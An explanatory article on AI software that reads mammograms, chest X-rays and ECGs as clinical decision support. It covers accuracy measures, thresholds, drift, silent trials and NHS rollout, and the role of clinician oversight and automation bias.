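# Automated reading of medical images and ECGs as decision support: pilot results, clinician oversight and automation bias

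## What is being read, by whom, and what decision support means

In hospital imaging and electrocardiography, decision support means software that interprets an X-ray, scan, mammogram or electrocardiogram (ECG) and gives advice while a clinician remains responsible for the decision. The advice may be a printed diagnosis, a mark on the image, a score or a place in the reading queue. Hospitals began using such programs for ECGs in the early 1970s and for mammograms in the late 1990s. Most newer products use neural networks, which learn to recognise disease from large collections of past cases. Radiologists call whoever interprets an examination its reader, a term that now includes programs.

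### Who reads an image and who reads an ECG

Normally a radiographer takes the image and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, writes the report. In emergency care, someone else often reads the image first. NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, describes how this works for a suspected fracture. A nurse, practitioner or doctor examines the patient and requests an X-ray, and someone in the urgent care centre makes a first interpretation. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer then writes the definitive report. In its guideline, NICE asks for this report before the patient goes home, but its clinical experts described delays of days to weeks. By then the patient has usually been treated, or left untreated, based on the first reading.

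The people who first read X-rays in urgent care are typically not radiology specialists, or have little experience with X-rays, according to *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (Farmer, Coelho and colleagues, 2026). They may also be working at night with fewer colleagues around. NICE cites published estimates that around 3% to 10% of fractures are missed or diagnosed late.

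A 12-lead ECG records the heart's electrical activity through ten electrodes on the limbs and chest. The machine turns their signals into twelve traces, and the reader judges the shape, size and timing of the waves. The reader is usually whichever clinician is at the bedside, such as an emergency doctor, general practitioner, paramedic or nurse, and sometimes a cardiologist. Clinicians seldom see the traces alone, because the machine prints a diagnosis with them. Computers were already interpreting more than 100 million ECGs a year by 2006, according to *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*.

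In many hospitals, a physician later confirms or corrects the machine's text. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated and final versions of 159,630 reports from a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians had changed 31.3% of them, but this is not an error rate, because the study counted any difference in wording as a change. Where the machine had printed "anterior infarct", meaning heart-attack damage to the front wall of the heart, physicians deleted the phrase 44.6% of the time.

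### Single reading, double reading and arbitration

For most examinations, one person interprets the image and signs the report. Breast screening is the main exception. In England, the NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires two readers to interpret every mammogram. The computer system can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, although paperwork sometimes reveals it. The guidance cites evidence that blind second reading finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms.

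When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides whether to call the woman back. Some services also arbitrate when both readers see an abnormality, to lower a high recall rate. An arbitrator can discard false alarms but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, because nobody sends that case to arbitration. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double reading arbitration improves cancer detection mammograms* describes an analysis of 805,206 women at 33 UK centres, in which double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than single reading.

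It also takes a lot of specialists' time. Two trained people look at each screening mammogram, and about 97% of them are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. The College campaigns for more radiologists, and the shortfall depends on its own estimate of need. The growth rates are harder to dispute. Over five years, the number of complex scans rose by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets them grew by 3.9% a year. Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, extra paid sessions and temporary staff to cover the gap.

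The Royal College of Radiologists found that three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, and more than half use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, nearly three in four reported no effect on their workload.

### How to measure a reading

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the reading flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the reading does not flag. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test of a computer program on 200 ECGs recorded before the patients reached hospital. Half came from patients with STEMI, a heart attack that shows ST elevation on the ECG and requires the artery to be reopened immediately. The program flagged 58 of these 100 patients, a sensitivity of 58%, and none of the other 100, a specificity of 100%. Used alone, the program would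 have missed 42 patients who needed immediate treatment.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is, which catches many people out. Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021), in *Automated ECG Interpretation*, take a population of 10,000 in which 500 people have some abnormality, and a program with sensitivity and specificity of 80% each. It correctly flags 400 of the 500. It also flags 20% of the 9,500 healthy people, which is 1,900. Of 2,300 flagged people, then, only 400 have the abnormality:

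400 ÷ (400 + 1,900) = 17.4%

Screening lives with this problem permanently, because nearly everyone screened is well.

*Recall* means calling a screened person back for further tests. In an English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, double reading led to the recall of 34 in every 1,000 women (3.4%). The positive predictive value was 21.1%, so about seven of those 34 had cancer, and the other 27 went through the worry and the tests without having it.

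An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen, such as a malignant lump found in November after a normal mammogram in March. Some of these tumours were visible on the mammogram and the readers missed them, while others grew afterwards. Screening programmes track the number of interval cancers closely because they don't biopsy women with normal results and have few other ways of learning what they missed.

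All of these measures depend on a *reference standard*, the evidence taken as the truth about a case. For fracture software, NICE uses the report of the radiologist or reporting radiographer. If that person misses a hairline fracture that the software flags, the flag counts as a false alarm. The choice of standard can even change which program looks best. Macfarlane and Kennedy describe a European project that tested ECG programs on 1,220 patients. The programs' sensitivities and specificities differed depending on whether they were compared with the patients' clinical diagnoses or with the joint opinion of eight cardiologists. In one example they give, a patient has high blood pressure and an enlarged heart but an essentially normal ECG. A program that reports "normal" is counted as correct against the cardiologists' opinion but wrong against the clinical diagnosis.

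### From ECG rules to neural networks

Computer reading began with the ECG. Macfarlane and Kennedy date the first attempt to 1957, in Hubert Pipberger's laboratory at a veterans' hospital in Washington, DC. Pipberger's program attached a probability to each possible diagnosis. Two years later, in the same city, Cesar Caceres instead programmed the criteria that cardiologists already used. One such rule might report a thickened heart muscle if the main upward wave in a certain lead exceeds 1.5 millivolts. By about 1971, Glasgow Royal Infirmary was routinely using a minicomputer to interpret ECGs. Microprocessors later allowed the recording machine to do the analysis itself, though the first such machines were the size of a washing machine.

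Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) reported the results of the European project in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*. The median program classified 69.7% of cases correctly, compared with 76.3% for the median cardiologist, and the best programs came close to the best cardiologists.

Mammography followed, with a more modest kind of program. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker, the first commercial system for computer-aided detection. *Expanding Horizons* describes how a laser scanner digitised the film and two algorithms searched the image, one for clusters of at least three bright specks (calcifications) and the other for masses with lines radiating from the centre. The program marked what it found, and the radiologist interpreted the marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* records that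 the FDA required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before looking at the marks.

Uptake of computer-aided mammogram reading depended more on payment than on evidence. In 2001, fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms had a computer-aided reading. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for the technique in 2002, and by 2008, 74% of screening mammograms among its patients had one. These figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

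Two large US studies then tested whether the software helped. The first covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 centres, seven of which adopted the software during the study. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with the software, 32% more women came back for tests and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in cancer detection. Defenders could reply that the software was new, the readers were still learning, and the images were on film.

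Lehman and colleagues addressed those objections by studying 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and repeating the analysis without each radiologist's first year of use. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 examinations in both groups. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urge caution about that last comparison, which comes from a subgroup of an observational study, but it gives little sign of a benefit that the overall results missed.

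The software did better in the English trial, from 2008, which included 31,057 women. Most of their mammograms were read both by two readers and by one reader using the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with the software found 198, with a slightly higher recall rate (3.9% against 3.4%). This is hard to reconcile with the American results. If two readers do better than one, and one reader with the software does about as well as two, the software should have helped the Americans as well. Perhaps readers in a trial attend to the software's marks more carefully than readers in a busy clinic.

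The marks were also hard to attend to because so many were false. Even if the software raised sensitivity by a fifth, as Lehman and colleagues suppose, it would find about one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one correct mark.

With deep learning, developers give a many-layered neural network a large number of labelled examples, and the network finds its own distinguishing features, so developers no longer have to describe what a calcification or an infarct looks like. Some of those features are not ones cardiologists look for. Macfarlane and Kennedy cite a network that identified people prone to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from ECGs recorded while their rhythm was normal, with sensitivity and specificity of about 79%. They also note that when the labels are cardiologists'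 own readings, the network learns to imitate cardiologists, and its developers cannot easily show that it does better.

### Four jobs for the software

A program's purpose matters at least as much as how it works. Some software, such as the ImageChecker, marks a region for attention without rating how suspicious it is. Other software adds a score or category of suspicion to the finding. Vara puts almost all modern breast software in this second group, and an ECG machine's printed diagnosis is similar. In both cases a clinician still looks at the whole examination, and the danger lies in how the software's advice affects that reading.

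Triage software uses a score to order the queue, moving a scan with a probable brain haemorrhage to the top of the list, or to decide whether a mammogram gets one reader or two. An error can do harm even if nobody sees advice from the software, because a scan wrongly scored as harmless is left waiting. Software that reports alone issues a result that no clinician has read, so it is not decision support. Vara has announced European certification for doing this with clearly normal mammograms, which it says is a first.

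### The argument that a clinician will catch the errors

The case for letting imperfect software into the clinic has hardly changed in fifty years. An evaluation in 1976, which *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* cites, put the accuracy of ECG programs at 80% and concluded that an experienced physician should read the trace again. The program will make mistakes, on this view, but a clinician stands between the mistake and the patient. As arithmetic:

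errors that reach patients = (share of cases the software gets wrong) × (share of those errors the clinician fails to correct)

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the clinician misses 10% of its errors, 1% of cases go wrong. But a clinician who misreads one case in ten when working alone may do much worse on the cases the software gets wrong, partly because those cases are hard for clinicians too and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. If the clinician misses half the software's errors, 5% of cases go wrong.

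*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had diagnosed one of those two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 of them (9%), which gives a seemingly good positive predictive value of 91%. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected (about 40%), and 12 patients then received anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots and can cause bleeding) that they did not need. The study relied on patient records and a single program, so the 40% may not hold elsewhere.

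Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms*, accept the argument but see a weakness in it. They say an experienced reader must check the machine, yet the inexperienced physicians who order many of the ECGs may accept its diagnosis uncritically. The results from Chiu and colleagues partly fit this concern. Physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of automated reports and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, but those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%. These percentages don't show which group was right more often. To find that out, researchers have to know the correct answer independently and observe what clinicians do when the software is wrong.

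## How the software turns an image or ECG into advice

A program that reads mammograms or ECGs first checks that the examination is usable. A neural network then converts the image or trace into a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the program compares that number with a threshold to decide what message, if any, to show the clinician. Older ECG programs use measurements and written rules instead of a neural network. The clinician normally sees only the final message, so a fault in an earlier step is hard to recognise from the advice.

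### Checking the input

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms from the NHS. The system accepts only examinations with exactly the four standard views, two of each breast. It rejects an examination if any image is smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, if the woman has breast implants, or if the first human reader wants pictures retaken for technical reasons. A screening service that uses the system as its second reader therefore still needs a second human reader for some women.

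Sometimes the software cannot process a large number of images. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, began with 28,016 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The commercial program they tested could not process 485 of them because of technical problems or incomplete images. Another 4,256 came from a site whose mammography machine was incompatible with the program until September 2023.

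The usual problem with an ECG is noise from a shivering patient or a loose electrode. Marquette 12SL, a GE program installed in ECG machines around the world, grades the leads green, yellow or red for muscle tremor, a swaying baseline, electrical interference and electrode noise. *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* excluded every recording with a red grade. A hospital still has to assess a patient with chest pain whose recording is poor, but it can repeat the recording.

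Some developers also clean the signal. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to let networks trained in Montreal work on other hospitals' equipment. The software filters out slow baseline movement when it overwhelms the heart's signal, reduces interference from mains electricity, and rescales the voltages to match the Montreal recordings.

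### From image to score

To a computer, a mammogram is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional neural network passes small filters across the grid and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and bright specks, and later layers respond to combinations of them. The last layer reduces the results to a score. During training, an algorithm compares the score for each example with its label (1 for cancer, 0 for none) and adjusts the filters slightly to shrink the difference. It repeats this many times across a very large collection of examples.

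Vara has described most of the steps its mammography system takes from image to advice. PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's national screening programme, used this system (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). Vara developed it using more than two million images, and radiologists drew outlines on over 200,000 of them. The system scores each image separately, including the woman's earlier mammograms if it has them, and then combines these scores into one for the examination, from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).

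### Where the labels come from

The labels determine what the score measures. For Vara's system, they came from radiologists' reports, marks on the images and biopsy results, and the developers used later screening rounds to confirm the examinations labelled normal. A report records a radiologist's opinion, which may be wrong. A biopsy is nearly conclusive, but only women already suspected of having cancer have one. Follow-up reveals cancers that everyone missed, but it takes years.

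A program's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how long patients are followed. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that the original screening had found, the Google system's sensitivity was 91%. It fell to 54% when they also counted cancers found over the following 39 months. The first human readers' sensitivity was 44% on that longer count, so the system's lower figure mostly reflects cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time of screening.

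Developers of ECG software rely heavily on cardiologists' opinions. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia* reports that 171 of 177 studies of ECG software for heart attacks and poor blood supply to the heart treated cardiologists' annotations as the correct answer. Only four used coronary angiography, the X-ray examination that shows whether an artery is blocked.

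Cardiologists can't annotate a million traces individually, so developers usually extract the labels from existing reports. For the Montreal networks, two cardiologists sorted 10,075 distinct phrases into 77 diagnoses, with a third settling disagreements, and software then used those categories to label the reports. In *Signal or noise?*, a Dutch study of methods for explaining ECG networks, the labels were the 12SL program's statements unless a physician had corrected them. Such labels may be good enough for comparing explanation methods, but a network trained on them for clinical use could inherit the mistakes of the program it was meant to improve on.

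### Measured waves and raw signals

12SL and the University of Glasgow program work in much the same way. *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* describes how they first combine the recorded beats into one typical beat. They then measure its features, take a few others, such as heart rate, from the whole recording, and derive diagnostic statements from the measurements. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives a simple rule, in which the program prints "first degree heart block" if the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. This interval is the delay between the start of electrical activity in the upper chambers of the heart and its start in the lower ones.

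A doctor who doubts that statement can measure the interval on the printed ECG. GE also publishes 12SL's decision rules in a manual, although it keeps the code that measures the waves secret. But a wrong measurement can make a sound rule produce a wrong diagnosis, and the program can report only the diagnoses for which someone has written a rule.

A network trained on the raw signal does not have that limit. It can predict conditions that doctors cannot see on the trace, if the developers can get the labels from another source. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues got their labels for weak heart muscle by pairing each ECG with a heart ultrasound (echocardiogram) from around the same time. To predict atrial fibrillation, they used ECGs from people in normal rhythm and recorded who developed the disorder within five years.

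The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The better of the two Montreal networks reached 0.926 for a badly weakened heart muscle and 0.742 for atrial fibrillation within five years. That network had first trained on unlabelled ECGs, with some of the leads hidden, to learn the general structure of a trace. This pretraining helped most where labelled cases were scarce. On 127 ECGs from people with long QT syndrome, an inherited rhythm disorder, the network distinguished two genetic types with an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.850 for the network without pretraining.

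The two methods overlap, since some networks receive measured intervals along with the raw signal. Even so, the method used matters a good deal to whether a clinician can check the advice. A doctor can look at the trace and disagree with a report of heart block. But when the software reports a probable weak heart muscle in a patient whose trace looks normal, the doctor can't check this on the trace and has to order an ultrasound or accept the result unverified.

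### Two thresholds in one system

Lowering a threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Instead of relying on a single compromise, Vara's system uses two networks, each with its own threshold. The developers tuned one for sensitivity, so that very few cancers would fall below its threshold, and the system tags examinations below it "normal". They tuned the other for specificity, so that an examination above its threshold is very suspicious. They set both thresholds on earlier German screening data, aiming to tag about 60% of examinations "normal" and trigger an alert on about 1.5%.

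Out of 10,000 mammograms, roughly 6,000 get the "normal" tag, 150 trigger an alert and 3,850 get no message. The tag is visible in the list of cases before the radiologist opens the images. The alert is a safety net that appears only after the radiologist has called the case normal, and it marks the suspicious region. Eisemann and colleagues counted 3,959 triggered alerts among the women whose mammograms were read with the software. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. The rest were not shown because the radiologist had already found the examination suspicious.

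The software gives no advice on the middle group because its scores there are the least decisive. A radiologist can still infer from a missing "normal" tag that the software did not classify the case as normal. Screening with the software found more cancers than screening without it (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 women), but that comparison can't show how much each threshold contributed.

Choosing a threshold involves a judgement about how many false alarms one extra cancer is worth, even when a formula appears to make the choice. Blum and colleagues used a common formula, the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest value of:

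sensitivity + specificity − 1

This formula gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, one point of sensitivity represents 0.6 of a cancer and one point of specificity represents about 99 healthy women, so the formula allows about 166 false alarms to find one more cancer. The resulting threshold flagged 18.6% of the Swiss mammograms, whereas the human readers had sent only 6.3% to a consensus discussion. Kelly and colleagues instead sought the highest sensitivity that each NHS service could manage within its limits on recalls and arbitration.

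### How often a flag is right

A program's positive predictive value can change greatly when it moves from one setting to another. Suppose a hypothetical program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 examinations in each of two places. In a screening programme, 60 people have the disease, which is close to the cancer detection rate in PRAIM. In a hospital clinic, where doctors refer people with symptoms, 1,000 have it.

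| Illustrative result | Screening programme | Hospital clinic |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the disease | 60 | 1,000 |
| Found | 48 | 800 |
| Missed | 12 | 200 |
| People without the disease | 9,940 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 497 | 450 |
| All flags | 545 | 1,250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.8% | 64% |

In screening, the program raises about ten false alarms for every cancer it finds. In the clinic, most of its flags are correct, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same. A radiologist who learned to trust its flags in the clinic would trust them far too much in screening.

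The chance that an unflagged person has the disease also differs between screening and the clinic. Of the 9,455 people the program leaves unflagged in screening, 12 have the disease, or about 1 in 790. In the clinic, 200 of 8,750 do, or about 1 in 44. The screening figure is low in large part because 99.4% of the women were healthy to begin with.

A higher threshold would make each flag more likely to be right. If sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity rose to 99%, the program would find 36 of the 60 cancers, 12 fewer than at the lower threshold. It would raise about 99 false alarms, so 27% of its flags would be right.

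### What appears on the screen

The simplest output is a category. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* describes a Dutch network that sorts ECGs into four groups, from normal to acutely abnormal, according to how quickly someone should consult a cardiologist. A category is easy to act on, but it doesn't show whether the model's score was far or barely above the threshold.

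Other programs produce a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its influence on the score. Colour can be a practical problem. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, testers sent a program back to its developer partly because it highlighted findings in colour, which is hard to make out on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. Heatmaps also show clinicians where to look, but not what about that area raised the score. In *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage*, for example, the average heatmaps for a network that detects poor heart function were strongest over three of the twelve leads, but didn't show which features of those leads raised the score.

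A third kind of output is a number that looks like a probability but may not be one. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) studied EchoNext-Mini, a public network that predicts faults in the heart's valves, muscle and chambers from an ECG. Its average score for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, was 0.40, but only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. The scores still ranked patients fairly well, but a doctor who read 0.40 as a 40% risk would greatly overestimate the danger.

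The network's scores for single conditions behaved roughly as if half of all patients had each one. The researchers largely corrected this with a formula that brings in how common the condition was in the training data:

odds of disease = odds from the score × odds of disease in the training data

Suppose 5% of the training patients had the condition. A score of 0.40 gives odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, and the training odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.035, which is a probability of about 3%. A score of 0.80 becomes a probability of about 17%.

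The most elaborate output is a drafted report. One of the two main ways to produce it is to attach a standard sentence to each finding. For example, the software inserts "pleural effusion" if the score for fluid around the lung is above a threshold and "no pleural effusion" if it is below. ECG machines have long worked like this. The program in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform*, for example, checks the signal quality, measures the waves, applies its rules and assembles a preliminary report. Neural networks can now supply the findings instead, and Chiu and colleagues cite evidence that physicians make fewer major changes to the resulting ECG reports than to reports from the 12SL program.

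The other way is to train a network on pairs of images and the reports that radiologists wrote about them. One part of the network converts the image into a list of numbers. Another part, a language model, uses those numbers and the text so far to choose each word or part of a word in the report. It may also use the patient's history and earlier reports. These drafts read much more like a radiologist's own and could save more typing. They can also contain fluent sentences that the image does not support, such as "unchanged since the previous examination" for a patient with no previous examination. With either method, the radiologist cannot tell from the finished sentence how uncertain the software's output was.

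### Where the chain breaks

Software can fail on unfamiliar input in two ways. The scores may all shift up or down while sick patients still score higher than healthy ones, in which case a new threshold restores most of the performance. The software may also get worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, which a new threshold cannot fix.

Poor image acquisition can worsen the software's ranking of cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which a network read the same 100 microscope slides of thyroid cells twice, once from a laboratory scanner and once from smartphone photographs. The AUC was 0.978 with the scanner and 0.895 with the phone. Because the slides were identical, differences between patients can't explain the gap. Training with artificially varied colours raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960.

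The mammography program that Blum and colleagues tested in Switzerland detected fewer cancers on Philips machines than on others. With one threshold for every machine, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% of those on Philips machines. Half of the cancers on Philips machines scored 28 or less out of 100, compared with a median of about 75 on the other two. A lower threshold for Philips raised the sensitivity there to 77.1%, still well below the others. An executive of the program's manufacturer told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so unfamiliar equipment is a likely but unproven explanation. The Philips result is also based on just 35 cancers, 33 of which human double reading had found.

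Otabor and colleagues recently tested the EchoNext-Mini network at a new hospital by running it, without retraining, on data from 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its AUC for any structural heart disease fell modestly, from 0.820 on test patients at the New York hospital where it was developed to 0.790 in Boston. The AUC for aortic stenosis fell more, from 0.859 to 0.783, while the AUC for a leaking mitral valve did not change.

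The researchers had already reproduced the published New York results, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the weaker results in Boston. The Boston patients were older, and 69% of them were white, compared with 29% in New York. The Boston data also lacked one of the network's inputs, the atrial rate, which the researchers had to set to zero. Part of the fall may come from the labels rather than the network. For example, Boston's ultrasound records lacked one of the wall measurements that New York had used to diagnose a thickened heart muscle, so the researchers used another. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the original and larger EchoNext model now has FDA approval, so these local differences are a practical concern.

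Performance can also change at a hospital that has used the software for years. This change, called drift, can come from new equipment, different patients or a change in medical practice. Kelly and colleagues saw its effects when they ran the Google system silently at two London screening services in late 2023, with thresholds set on mammograms from around 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was still 0.98, so the system ranked cases as well as before and the threshold was the main problem. New thresholds brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10%. One probable cause was a newer model of mammography machine. In the older data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on that model, against 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

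An update to the imaging equipment can also change how many patients the software recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a regional UK programme that began with the manufacturer's threshold, at which the software would have recalled 48.3% of women. Adjusting the threshold locally reduced this to 13.0%. An upgrade to the mammography machines' own software then roughly tripled the rate, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each version.

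Updates to the reading software carry the same risk. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 in a new version of a program that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Keeping the old threshold cut the specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, so more than three-quarters of the people without tuberculosis would have been flagged. A hospital that monitors its flag rate would notice such a jump within days. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to spot, because the missed patients go home with a normal result.

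## How hospitals introduce the software and where it enters the workflow

A hospital usually introduces reading software in stages. It chooses a task, buys a program, connects it to the image archive and tests it on past cases. It then runs the program on live cases without showing anyone the results, trains staff, lets some of them use it, and later extends it to more staff and patients.

Hospitals can take years to introduce the software. NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund in 2023 with £21 million for chest X-ray and chest CT software at 66 trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals. It expected the first trusts to start using the software that December, but none did until spring 2024. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, reports that 24 trusts were using it by November 2024 and 43 by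 June 2025. By July 2026, 64 trusts were using AI routinely and it supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026).

### Choosing a task and buying a program

The trusts bought their software through 12 regional imaging networks, and each network chose one program for all its trusts. Networks with long waiting lists wanted software to pick out urgent scans, while those with many misplaced feeding tubes wanted software to check the tubes' position. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that quality counted for 40% to 80% of a bid's score and price for 20% to 50%.

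Each network received between four and nine bids. Some of the clinicians and managers who scored the bids doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell them apart. Few bids took account of the local computer systems that the networks had described. Of the 16 suppliers that bid to the ten networks in the study, only two won. Losing suppliers disputed decisions and sometimes brought legal challenges, which slowed the contracts. NHS England had expected signatures by November 2023, but the three networks that the researchers followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024.

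A contract doesn't guarantee that the program will stay available. One trust had to stop using its software when the supplier went bankrupt, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers.

### Connecting the program and getting approval

Radiology departments keep images in one system, the picture archive, and requests, worklists and reports in another. The software has to receive every eligible image from the archive and return its result to the right patient's entry. Trusts in the same network often had different systems, so technical staff had to repeat the work at each one. One network avoided the repetition because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the project to move its trusts to a common archive, which delayed this program but should make the next one easier to install. ECG software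 can be simpler to introduce, because a program such as 12SL comes built into the recording machine.

Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection approvals. Many could not or would not accept forms in another trust's format, and some committees met infrequently. Where there was no project manager, clinicians and other staff did this work on top of their normal jobs. The Nuffield Trust interview suggests that using non-specialists sometimes delayed the start.

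### Testing on past cases

Before using the program on patients, a hospital can run it on images from its own archive that already have reports and often a final diagnosis. Pettit, Ryan and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in Berkshire and Surrey. Three of the five researchers worked for Annalise, the program's maker.

Past cases can also help a hospital configure the program. Annalise's chest X-ray software looks for up to 124 findings, such as a lung mass or a collapsed lung, but has no finding called "cancer". So each hospital must decide which findings move an X-ray to the front of the queue. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) compared how often each finding appeared in 1,282 patients with lung cancer and in 13,802 X-rays that general practitioners had requested in Greater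 Manchester. They then tried three lists of findings.

| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers prioritised, of 1,282 | Share of GP X-rays prioritised |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 1,164 (90.8%) | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen with clinicians' judgement | 1,229 (95.9%) | 21.6% |
| All 41 candidates | 1,247 (97.3%) | 37.9% |

Using 41 findings instead of 32 catches another 18 cancers but prioritises nearly twice as many X-rays, which makes the priority label less useful. The team settled on 32. It could not choose the findings by statistics alone, because worn spinal joints were also more common in the cancer group, whose members were on average 12 years older.

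These sensitivities would probably be lower in everyday use, because the cancer group included only patients whose original report had already described an abnormality, and the researchers tested the lists on the same patients they had used to draw them up.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the program reads live cases while clinicians work without seeing its output. This can expose problems that don't show up in older data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The developers found that the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. The poor predictions had not affected any infant's care.

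Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a much larger silent trial at five NHS sites over 12 months. They tested whether Annalise's software could identify normal chest X-rays, which could then wait while radiologists read the others. Of 63,083 X-rays, the software classified 50,661 (80%) as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal.

Compared with the radiologists' reports, the program had a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 35%. Of the X-rays it classified as normal, 94% were also normal according to the radiologists' reports, which leaves roughly 750 disagreements. In 412 of these, language software had mislabelled the radiologist's report. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 X-rays on which the program had missed something clinically significant, usually a lesion that was subtle or partly hidden by other structures.

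Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. A hospital that plans to act on the "normal" label needs the rate among the 12,422 X-rays that received that label, which is 0.25%, or about 1 in 400. The 31 misses exclude any abnormality that both the program and the radiologist missed, because those cases produced no disagreement to review.

By design, a silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice. Many also leave some doubt about the program's accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' true clinical condition. The review found no formal guidelines for running such trials.

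### Training and live use

In most of the networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied, the supplier trained a few clinicians as "super users", who then taught their colleagues. The sessions covered the areas highlighted on the image, the bar showing the software's confidence, and how to record agreement or disagreement. Trainers also taught staff to complete their own assessment before opening the software's result, and to give their own assessment precedence.

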